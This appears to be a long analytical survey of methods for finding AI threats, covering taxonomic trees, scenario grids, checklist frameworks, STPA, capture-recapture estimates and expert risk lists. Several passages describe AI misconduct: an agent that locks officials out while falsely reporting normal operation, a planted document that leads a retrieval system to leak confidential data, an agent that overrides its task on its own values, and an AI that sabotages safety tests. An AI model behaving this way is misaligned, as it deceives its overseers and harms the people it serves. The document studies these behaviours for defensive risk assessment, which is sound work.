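A threat can also be covered without clearly belonging to one type. For example, a terrorist might use a company's chatbot to help make a virus. The questions concern the AI's creators, who did not intend any harm, so the case is Type 3, or Type 4 if the company expected a substantial risk and released the chatbot anyway. But the discussion of Type 5 includes AI that falls into the wrong hands, which suggests that the case belongs there. That discussion does not mention biological weapons, and its examples are a delivery drone that carries explosives and a therapy program altered to cause psychological trauma. Two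 analysts could reasonably file the virus under different types, and none of the types would give much help to an analyst who had not already thought of it.

### When an empty branch helps

Defenders of exhaustive trees can reply that an almost empty branch shows experts where to look. The success of general headings in Gettys's parking experiment somewhat supports this. "No unified group is accountable" is a heading of this kind because, unlike "other", it suggests a type of situation.

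Critch and Russell show how such a heading can expose a gap. In 2015, Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI by whether the danger arose on purpose, by mistake or from the system's surroundings, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They object that this assumes an AI's creators share one intention. Asking what happens when they don't brings up harms from many systems with different purposes. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes.

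However, a branch may be empty because nobody has explored it or because whoever made the tree thought its contents were obvious. Critch and Russell gave Type 5 no story because they thought such harm was easy to imagine. Someone who uses the tree to find neglected threats cannot tell which reason applies without reading the explanation, and the car experiment suggests that many people would not notice that anything was missing.

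### Looking for a pathway that a tree revealed

The production web is the best candidate for a threat that Critch and Russell's questions might have uncovered, but Critch had published the story two years earlier. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells it in three versions. In one, companies automate their managers first; in another, they automate their engineers first; in the third, banks automate too. Humanity dies out in all three because competition keeps pushing companies to automate, no matter who takes each step. Changing a story's details to see which parts of the outcome depend on them is a useful technique that doesn't require a tree.

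Critch also credited the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans, and researchers who had written about risks that come more from the structure of a situation than from any one actor. When Critch announced *TASRA* in 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, he wrote that many of its ideas would not be new to readers there. He hoped to persuade a wider public that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

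The smaller stories, such as the email assistant, may have been original. Critch and Russell do not say whether they thought of these stories by working through the questions or wrote them afterwards to illustrate the types. Neither they nor Barrett and Baum identify a pathway that they found because of their tree.

Later researchers have used the taxonomy mainly as a source of categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024) includes it among the classifications its compilers found in a systematic search. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses it among broad overviews of catastrophic risk whose coverage and categories seem "fairly subjective". Even an exhaustive tree can be subjective in this way, because someone has to choose its questions and logic guarantees only that the answers cover every case.

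*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides outcomes differently from Critch's earlier taxonomy. It covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, and classifies them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention came from a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. The earlier taxonomy had no branch for killing intended by an AI, and would classify such a case by what the AI's creators had expected. The new paper has one story for each of its five categories. In the story of unintended killing, which is close to the production web, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland and most people starve.

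The five categories that Critch and Tsimerman describe as exhaustive cover all killings, but they leave out the possibility that humanity dies out because people stop having children. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge the omission and apologise in case it is a mistake. Nobody could find this possibility by answering their questions, which all start from the assumption that people have been killed.

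## Grids and checklists applied to AI systems

People building a grid choose only the features that a harm can have. The combinations then follow automatically, including some that nobody had in mind, whereas people building a tree have to decide how its parts fit together. But a grid can still be built on the wrong features, and someone has to read the combinations.

### A grid with no column for speed

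Suppose a team is looking for ways in which AI could harm a country through its government. The team draws a grid with five dimensions and four values for each:

| What starts it | What the AI contributes | Where it acts | Why safeguards fail | What the country loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal | Expert knowledge | Tax and payment systems | Nobody installed any | Money |
| A hostile state | Persuasion | Elections | An attacker gets around them | Lives |
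| A careless developer | Fast, cheap labour | Emergency services | Officials ignore the warnings | Public trust |
| The AI itself | Day-to-day decisions | Ministries | Officials rely on the AI's own reports | Control over its government |

The grid has five columns of four values, which give 1,024 combinations. Reading them all at one a minute would take about 17 hours. Checking pairs of values for consistency, as FFI did, is much quicker. The five columns form 10 pairs of columns with 16 pairs of values in each, which makes 160 checks.

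The combination in the bottom row could describe an AI agent that runs the ministries' computers and locks officials out overnight, while reporting that everything is normal. It could equally describe 15 years in which officials approve more and more of the AI's recommendations without reading them, until nobody knows how to govern without it. Both stories have the same five values, so an analyst who thinks of the overnight version may mark the combination as done without considering the slow one. But an emergency shutdown that might stop the overnight takeover would do little about the slow one, because nobody would ever think of using it.

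The team can separate the two stories by adding a sixth column for speed, with the values "sudden" and "gradual". This doubles the combinations to 2,048. The number of pairs to check rises only from 160 to 200, because each of the 20 existing values is paired with the two new ones.

The team will probably realize it needs the column only if someone has already thought of a slow loss of control, in which case the grid didn't find that threat. But once the column is there, the team has to consider a gradual version of every other harm on the grid, such as a criminal who uses AI to take a few cents from each of millions of tax refunds, year after year. A grid can thus help a team apply a distinction learned from one threat to all the others.

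### Fifteen million futures and four scenarios

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey built a much larger grid in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the journal *Futures* published in 2023. Kilian and Bailey worked at the National Intelligence University, a US government college. The grid has 14 dimensions of how advanced AI might develop, including the speed of progress, how widely the technology spreads, which region develops it first, the strength of international governance and the main technical danger. Each dimension has three or four values. The paper gives the total as 47, but its table lists 46.

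Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, which makes 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Reading them at one a minute would take about 126 years of full-time work. The researchers instead asked staff at AI companies, academics, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums how likely each value was and how much it would affect society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. Respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact score, 0.88 out of 1. They gave the highest likelihood score, 0.78, to the United States, Europe or a close ally developing advanced AI first.

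The respondents rated one value at a time. To score a pair, the researchers averaged the ratings of its two values. A fast takeoff (0.88) combined with strong international governance (0.15) therefore gets an impact score of about 0.52, whether governance slows the takeoff or comes too late to make a difference. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts instead judge how each factor affects the others, which is the information needed to find a dangerous combination.

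Asking about the pairs directly would have been feasible, since the grid contains 981 pairs of values from different dimensions and one person could answer them in about 16 hours at one pair a minute. Kilian and colleagues report using 1,120 pairs, so their total must include some repeats or values paired with themselves.

Kilian and colleagues then sorted the pairs into clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar numbers. The user chooses the number of clusters. The team settled on four and wrote a scenario for each.

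| Scenario | How advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, after more than 40 years, as countries turn inward | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | In 20 to 40 years, as powerful companies compete | Technology changes faster than institutions can manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | In 20 to 40 years, from many AI systems that communicate | Networks with the wrong goals get out of control |
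| Emergence | Within 20 years, in a sudden jump during an arms race | An AI that seeks power |

The method Kilian and colleagues used does not support their claim that the four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures". Two pairs can have similar scores but be unrelated, so being in the same cluster doesn't show that the conditions would occur together. Also, no one read the millions of complete combinations to see what the four scenarios left out.

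Some of the survey's results surprised the researchers. Respondents gave a 65% likelihood to AI systems that seek influence, far higher than expected, and 66% to an "AI ecology" in which many systems develop together. They gave a fast takeoff 45%, lower than expected. But all three possibilities were on the questionnaire, so the researchers were surprised only by how likely respondents thought they were.

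The Accelerating Change scenario comes closer to an unexpected combination. In it, AI advances by gaining a real or simulated body, and safety standards improve despite international rivalry. Kilian and colleagues call several of its conditions "less intuitive" and say similar scenarios seldom include them. But improving safety standards are not a neglected threat. Of the more worrying scenarios, Shadow Intelligent Networks closely follows a framework that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 2019, and Emergence resembles the sudden takeoff that Bostrom and others had described years earlier.

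The researchers did not compare their scenarios with an independent expert list, so their study provides no evidence that a grid of 15 million combinations finds threats that experts overlook. It is still a useful survey of the developments that worried people in 2022.

### Six known risks on a small grid

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in 2025, Ze Shen Chin uses a grid that one person could read in an afternoon. It has seven dimensions:

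| Dimension | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by working well or by failing? | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Who acts? | Humans, AI, both |
| Polarity | Does the harm come from one AI or from several interacting? | Single-agent, multi-agent |
| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of causes, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear, non-linear |
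| Reach | Does the harm spread beyond those directly involved? | Internalized, externalized |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? | First-order, second-order or higher |

Six dimensions have two values and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. Chin started with six risks that other people often discuss, rather than using the combinations to look for risks. The six were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He chose the first three because AI companies already test for them. He then described each risk with the seven dimensions and drew one pathway from hazard to harm.

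Chin marks a dimension "variable" when it is not specifically relevant to a risk. Even if "variable" counts as every possible value, the six risks cover at most 40 of the 192 combinations. Some of the remaining 152 probably make no sense, but others are worth examining. For example, none of the six risks combines an intention to harm with effects on outsiders. Yet in 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attribute to Russia's armed forces, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and severely disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk. An AI-assisted attack could spread in the same way.

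Another analyst might fill in the grid differently. Chin classifies an attack with a biological weapon as internalized, but "externalized" seems to fit his definition of reach better, because a pandemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. With Chin's classification, a reader who searched the grid for harms to outsiders would miss one of the deadliest, even though it is listed.

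The grid has no dimension for speed. Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control mainly by polarity and linearity. The sudden version involves a single AI and a direct chain of causes, while the gradual version involves many AIs and feedback loops. A single assistant that took over a government's decisions step by step over 15 years would therefore look like a sudden takeover. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the 2010 flash crash, in which share prices collapsed within minutes, though he explains that the shift to automated trading behind it took years. With a column for speed, he would have had to decide whether it described the crash or the shift.

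Chin acknowledges that his dimensions are subjective and his six risks are not exhaustive. He did not compare the results with an independent list, though such a comparison would show little because he took the risks from existing literature.

### A checklist for one AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework for assessing a particular AI system. They consider it impossible to list every way that AI could cause harm, so they ask assessors to sample the possibilities widely, at the cost of less detail about each. A spreadsheet leads the assessors through four categories:

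- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as make plans or use other software.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about dangerous subjects, such as biology or cybersecurity.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through internet access or permission to change files.
- **Impact domains** are the parts of individual lives, society and the natural world that could suffer.

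These categories divide into ten groups and about 60 "aspects". For each aspect, the assessors imagine the highest level it could plausibly reach in this system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also ask how the system could cause harm by succeeding and by failing. For example, a purchasing agent that is good at persuasion might talk a clerk into approving a bad payment, and one that reads invoices poorly might pay the wrong supplier.

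The question about success is valuable because it applies even when there is no attacker or fault. The agent that lets doubtful invoices through as a deadline approaches succeeds at avoiding late payments. That behavior had no obvious place in the STRIDE checklist, but an assessor who asks what could go wrong if the agent meets its targets has a fair chance of thinking of it.

### Following a planted document

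Wisakanto and colleagues trace one hazard through all six parts of a pathway. Their example is a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and can add documents from outside.

| Part of the pathway | What happens |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can manage its own data, including documents from outside |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker plants a document with false information or hidden instructions |
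| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and adds it to the collection |
| Propagation | During a routine query, the system retrieves the document and acts on it |
| Hazard near the harm | The system sends confidential data to someone who should not have it |
| Terminal aspect | People lose privacy and security |

This pathway runs forwards from a capability to a harm, but assessors can also start with the harm and work backwards. For example, for confidential data to leave the organisation, the system must have access to the data, a way to send it and something that causes it to do so. The cause could be a planted document or an employee's vague request that leads the system to attach the wrong file. Someone who started from incoming documents would be unlikely to think of the vague request. However, working forwards from a planted document may reveal harms unrelated to privacy,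 such as a payment to a fraudster's account.

The framework also supplies 26 "propagation operators", ways that a harm can spread or grow, which work much like the guidewords in HAZOP. If assessors apply "correlation" to the planted document, they may realise that many organisations' systems could read the same public document and leak data at once. "Accumulation" may lead them to imagine a system that leaks one customer's record a day, too little for anyone to notice. This operator can prompt people to consider gradual harm, even though the taxonomy has no dimension for how quickly harm develops.

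Wisakanto and colleagues took the planted document from a catalogue of AI agent failures that Microsoft researchers published in 2025. The example therefore shows how assessors can organise a known threat, but does not show that the framework would have led them to it.

### Where the checklist returns to brainstorming

About 60 aspects form roughly 1,800 pairs and 35,000 groups of three. In the more thorough versions of the assessment, assessors use a matrix to consider the pairs. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known threats and the assessors' own ideas instead of going through every combination. This is sensible, but some important threats need three aspects, and assessors will find those only if someone thinks of them. In one of the paper's examples, a system combines logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers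 to plan an attack that would be impossible with only two of them.

The assessors also decide when they have examined an aspect for long enough, and write down why. This record helps a later reader find a weak argument, but no rule prevents the team from stopping before it reaches the worst case. The score for each group of aspects is the risk level of its worst scenario, so if the team misses that scenario, the score will be too low even if it finds all the others.

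The spreadsheet gives example harms at six levels of severity. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people may anchor on the categories and examples, and Gettys's parking experiments suggest that the examples are the greater danger. Assessors could reduce anchoring by writing down their own ideas for each aspect before they look at the examples.

Wisakanto and colleagues say the time and expertise needed for a thorough assessment could be prohibitive for urgent decisions or small organisations. They report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but leave full case studies to future publications. Jackson and colleagues later called the method "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto was one of those colleagues.

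Wisakanto and colleagues have not compared the framework's results with an independent expert list. They also tell assessors to consult existing lists, including *The AI risk repository*, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. This is good advice for assessors who want to overlook as little as possible, but anyone measuring what the framework adds would have to withhold the repository from them until they had finished.

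### STPA and an agent with its own preferences

STPA starts from commands and feedback instead of a list of features. Chin recommends it for harms that involve feedback loops, and traditional methods for harms with a direct chain of causes. Mylius reports that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. Its tables connect each loss to a cause through seven columns. Three describe the particular case, three contain standard STPA categories, and one gives the characteristic of AI underlying the cause.

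One case involves an AI agent that flags conversations. The agent appears to work as expected, but it is deciding for itself which actions serve its own goals. In another entry, its developers have trained it to value privacy highly. A supervisor who looked only at the flags might see nothing wrong for months. The problem could appear when the agent found a dangerous conversation and decided that the speaker's privacy mattered more.

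The controller of the steam-driven pump in EPRI's blind test could misjudge the state of the plant, but unlike the agent, it had not learned to prefer one outcome over another. The paper classifies the agent's training in privacy as "inadequate operation" and a "flawed process model". An analyst could list every possible error in the agent's process model and still never ask what the agent has learned to value. The column for characteristics of AI encourages the analyst to ask this, but filling it in requires knowledge of how trained systems behave, which STPA cannot supply.

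None of the seven columns records whether experts had already thought of the cause, so the tables cannot show how many causes an independent list would miss.

### Letting a language model read the combinations

Most of these studies avoid reading complete combinations, but language models now make it possible to read far more of them.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of future technologies on Earth that distant observers might be able to detect, used a language model to help with a consistency check. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude argue for or against the consistency of pairs of values. People then scored each pair from 0 to 3 and kept those that scored at least 2. Three scenarios remained for the dimensions covering the economy, politics and society. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't show how well a model would find AI threats alone,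 because people made the final decisions and the subject was not AI risk.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to assessing every combination in a small grid. If using a model to assess and explain one combination costs one cent, all 2,048 combinations in the government grid would cost about $20, compared with 34 hours of a person's time. The 15 million combinations in Kilian's grid would cost about $151,000, which is expensive, but a government or a large AI company could afford it.

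People would still have to check what the model flags. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 combinations describe serious threats that nobody has listed, and the model flags 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 2,028, or about 101, a person has to check 119 combinations to find 18 real threats, a precision of about 15%. At one a minute, this takes two hours and is clearly worth doing. With the same error rate, Kilian's grid would produce about 750,000 false alarms, which would take more than six years of full-time work to check.

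The two threats that the model rejected are harder to recover. A person who read 100 of the 1,929 rejected combinations at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. Having the model name the pair of values that made it reject each combination would work better. The government grid with a column for speed has only 200 pairs, so a person could check every pair in less than four hours. Some rejections will depend on three or more values together and need a separate check.

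A language model can also suggest hazards and dimensions, which matters because reading more combinations doesn't fill in a missing dimension. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors use language models to generate ideas and that people select from the results. Because models learn from published work on AI risk, their suggestions may largely repeat it. A match between a model's list and a published one would therefore be weak evidence that either is complete.

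A more promising use is to look for combinations that contain more than one threat. The team could ask a model to write several very different stories for the same combination, then ask which safeguards would work in each. If an emergency shutdown would prevent the harm in one story but not in another, the grid probably lacks a dimension. In the government example, comparing the overnight takeover with the 15-year one would show the team that the grid needs a column for speed.

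## Expert lists of AI risks and how much each one misses

Researchers can also look for gaps in experts' lists of AI risks, because one team has collected many of these lists.

### Collecting the lists

People who write about AI risks often use one word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Peter Slattery of MIT and his colleagues built *The AI risk repository* partly to clear up such confusion. They looked for documents that sort AI risks into categories, copied every category and subcategory, and classified the results. The 2024 version contained 777 risks from 43 documents, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a report on a meeting organised with Columbia University. The current version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

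The search for documents was itself a small test of systematic enumeration. In April 2024, the team ran the same search terms through seven preprint collections and Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found about 13,000 records. Software moved the most promising records to the top, and two people read titles and abstracts, following stopping rules meant to catch 95% of the relevant documents.

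The search supplied 21 of the 43 documents in the first version, or 49%. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested the other nine. The procedure was designed to catch 95% of the relevant records, but only among those the search had returned, so it would miss any relevant report that was in none of the databases or used different words from the search terms.

The team also found a fault in how its software ranked the records in its queue. They had chosen four key papers that any good search should find, and the software placed one of them several thousand records down. When they switched to a different model, that paper appeared among the first two records. Threat analysts could test a new method the same way, by checking whether it finds a few threats they already know.

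### A third of the headings

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The documents cover eight of them on average, with a range from one to 20. The 2024 version had similar results. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough document in that version missed about 30% of the risks.

| Most often present | Share of documents | Most often absent | Share of documents |
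|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Risks from several interacting AI systems | 7% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Loss of a shared sense of reality | 16% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 21% |

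Together, three of the broadest documents cover all 24 subdomains. Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) cover 20, Uuk and colleagues (2025) add AI welfare and the loss of a shared reality, and G'sell (2024) adds unequal performance and the devaluation of human effort. Merging separate lists also worked well for Gettys's volunteers, but choosing three lists after seeing their scores exaggerates the benefit of merging.

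One third is not a fair estimate of recall for all of these documents, because many were not meant to cover every risk. Two cover only one subdomain each. One is a long study of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, and the other deals with environmental harm.

In another way, the figure overstates coverage, because a document that mentions one risk in a subdomain is counted as covering the whole subdomain. A list that includes malware scores the same under "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" as one that also includes engineered viruses and autonomous drones. Suppose each of the 24 subdomains contains ten risks. A list with one risk in each of eight subdomains covers 33% of the subdomains but only 8 of the 240 risks, or about 3%.

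The table of scores also includes some of the structured work on AI. Critch and Russell's tree, which has a place for every harm by design, covers four subdomains. Chin's grid of seven dimensions covers five. Kilian and colleagues' grid of 15 million combinations covers two, partly because some of its entries were too broad to fit any subdomain. These papers deal mainly with very large harms, so a better comparison is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, an expert list that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2023, which covers six. Four papers are too few to settle which approach is better, but the structured ones show no sign of broader coverage.

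Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into a grid to look for gaps in the experts' attention. The grid classifies each risk by who causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it arises before or after the AI's release. Humans who cause harm on purpose after release account for 18% of the risks, the largest share. AIs that cause harm on purpose before release account for less than 2%. An AI that sabotages its developer's safety tests would belong in that category. The grid cannot show whether experts overlooked such threats or considered them unlikely, but that category is a reasonable place to start looking for neglected threats.

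### A reference list built from the lists it measures

As with any pooled list, a risk that all 74 documents overlook isn't among the 24 subdomains, so missing it can't lower a document's score. The 2024 version had 23 subdomains. The team later added one for risks from interacting AI systems, and its description draws heavily on a 2025 paper. Before that addition, leaving out those risks didn't lower a document's score.

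Still, 31 new documents and 948 new entries led to only one new subdomain. The headings may now be nearly complete, but experts may also be repeating one another, or the coders may have fitted new ideas into old headings. The raw total of 1,725 entries doesn't show which explanation is right, since Jackson and colleagues note that many of the entries overlap.

Slattery and colleagues based their headings on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which they chose partly because it was one of the most comprehensive available. Some of the risks they had collected still did not fit, so they added headings for AI systems that pursue their own goals, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers.

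Three of the 74 documents are by Weidinger's group and overlap heavily, so they don't count as three independent opinions. The 2021 and 2022 documents each cover 13 subdomains and share at least 12 of them. The 2023 document covers all 13 of the 2022 subdomains plus two more.

### Estimating what every list missed

Capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, could in principle also estimate how many risks none of the lists include.

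Suppose one expert lists 40 AI risks and another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first expert found 12 of the second expert's 30, or 40%. If that expert also found 40% of all risks, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 risks, so about 42 are missing from both. Statisticians call this method the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software. A common variant by Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97. This variant gives an estimate even when the lists have no risks in common.

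The method suits some searches well. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) describes a search of just over 8,000 papers that found 271 relevant ones and missed an estimated one to six. Searching a fixed collection for one kind of paper is much easier than searching for ways AI could cause harm.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, states four assumptions behind the basic method, all of which AI risk lists violate: the total stays the same between samples, every item is equally likely to turn up, the samples are independent, and items are matched between samples without mistakes.

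The most obvious problem is that experts read each other's work. Suppose the second expert copies 12 more risks from the first expert's list in place of 12 original ideas. The overlap rises to 24, and the estimate falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The two lists now contain 46 different risks, so only four appear to be missing, although the real total is still 100.

**Famous risks** distort the estimate even when experts don't copy each other. If each expert has a 90% chance of listing each of 20 well-known risks and a 15% chance of listing each of 80 obscure ones, each list will have about 30 risks (18 well-known and 12 obscure), and two lists will share about 18. The estimate is then 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50, again half the true number. The experts agree because some risks are easy to think of, and this agreement makes their lists look more complete than they are.

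**Matching errors** usually push the estimate the other way. If someone misses six of the 12 shared risks because the experts worded them differently, the estimate doubles to 200. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes the same problem in wildlife research. Errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, so the population looks too large.

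The total number of risks also changes, since new AI abilities make new harms possible. A list from 2018 and one from 2025 are therefore samples from different sets of risks.

Copying and fame probably matter most for published lists, so an estimate would tend to be too low. But matching errors could make it too high, so it would not be a safe minimum. Methods for three or more lists can allow for pairs of lists that influence each other, but they still assume that nothing influences all the lists at once, as a famous book or paper easily could. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for the repository.

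The method would be more useful in an experiment where two teams study the same AI system independently and a third group matches their findings. Even then, its results would be hard to check. When Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspections, they applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of defects.

### Asking experts which risks matter most

An incomplete list does less harm if it omits only minor risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the repository's 24 subdomains in a three-round Delphi study, and 214 completed all three rounds.

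Experts judged the severity of risks only in the areas they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no extra precautions, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

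Without extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These are the five with the highest average severity, along with the share of the repository's documents that include them:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 21% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 60% |
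| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 41% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 37% |

The two risks at the top of this table are missing from about three quarters of the documents or more, so the risks experts leave out aren't all minor. But part of the gap comes from labelling. "Dangerous capabilities" include the ability to design weapons, and Slattery's coders gave each entry only one subdomain. They may have counted a document that discusses AI-designed viruses under "weapons" alone.

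With practical precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell for every risk but stayed above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24. These percentages deserve caution because the experts were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and the number who rated each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. A loss of $100 billion is also a far lower threshold than a million deaths. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, though the top three risks had the same average severity to two decimal places.

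The study is little help in finding missing risks, because the experts rated a fixed list. They also could not properly rate AI welfare, the subdomain that most documents omit. The scale had ten areas of harm, such as injury and loss of privacy, but none for harm to an AI system, so experts did not know how to score this risk. The team left AI welfare out of the main charts and warned readers not to treat its low scores as a sign that it is unimportant.

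### How AI developers choose their threats

Companies that build the most advanced AI work from much shorter lists. Their safety frameworks set out which dangers the companies test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues find that many of these frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or speed up AI research. They also find that the frameworks are less systematic in covering what surrounds the model, including the tools it can use and who has access to it.

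OpenAI was unusually explicit about how it chose the risks in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which tracked three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These rules are sensible for deciding where to run tests, but they make it hard for a slow harm to qualify while it still looks reversible, and they exclude any threat that nobody yet knows how to measure.

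Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, started with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then worked backwards, much like a fault tree, to the ways AI could contribute to them. This may reveal new routes to those outcomes, but it will not reveal a different kind of catastrophe because someone has to choose the outcomes first.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance.

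The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and their staff may look for new threats without such a promise. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also drew the benchmark from its own earlier work, so a company that disagreed with that approach would score badly. But a regulator or customer who has only the framework can't tell whether anyone at the company is looking for new threats.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

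The European Union has tried to make developers look beyond a fixed list. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Companies can meet those duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), or they can show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules began in August 2026.

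The Code combines a short compulsory list with an open search. Every company that signs must examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company must also compile a list of other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to critical infrastructure, harm to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company then considers the nature of these risks and their sources, such as the model's abilities, tendencies, tools and access, and decides which risks are systemic. For each systemic risk, it develops scenarios of how harm could happen.

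CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as part of a cycle that companies go through before major decisions such as a release. Companies identify risks, analyse them and judge whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, companies add safeguards and repeat the process.

This is a clear improvement on choosing three or four categories and stopping there, but the open part of the search is much harder to enforce than the compulsory part. A regulator can easily see that a company has left out one of the four compulsory risks, such as cyberattacks, but someone has to think of a risk outside the four before they can notice that it is missing. The Code tells companies what kinds of information to consider but lets them choose how to generate possibilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that it asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without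 defining it, and experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. One company might hold a workshop and another fill in a large grid, and both could reasonably say that they had complied.

### The case for a short list

People have limited time and attention, so a long list can be too much for them to use well. Scandariato's students had a catalogue of about 60 relevant threats and still missed most of them. Rating risks also takes more work as the list grows. In the prioritisation study, an expert who rated all 24 risks in full would have to supply 38 numbers for each: 10 for its severity, 14 for the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and 14 for the vulnerability of different industries. That is 912 answers, and rating all 1,725 entries in the repository would take 65,550. Saeri and colleagues accepted broad categories for this reason, even though "weapons and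 cyberattacks" puts a government's autonomous weapons programme together with one person misusing a chatbot.

Specialists can take months to test a model for a single danger. If a company spread the same specialists over 100 dangers, they would probably test all of them badly, and managers would struggle to tell which results should stop a release.

A short list also does less harm when the safeguards against the threats it includes work against those it leaves out. Strong protection against the theft of a model, for example, helps against every thief, including one with a plan that nobody has imagined. FFI used similar reasoning when it chose scenarios to cover the capabilities Norway needs rather than every possible attack. But protection against theft wouldn't stop officials from gradually handing their decisions to an AI they bought legally.

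These are good arguments for acting on a short list, but not for limiting the search to it. Considering a threat for ten minutes and setting it aside takes far less work than building a test for it. The order also matters, because a team that starts with four categories will mostly find threats that fit them.

The choice of question can also change which risks make the list. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to name their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24, but it came 20th in the severity ratings. A company that kept only the top ten risks would include it only if it used the first ranking.

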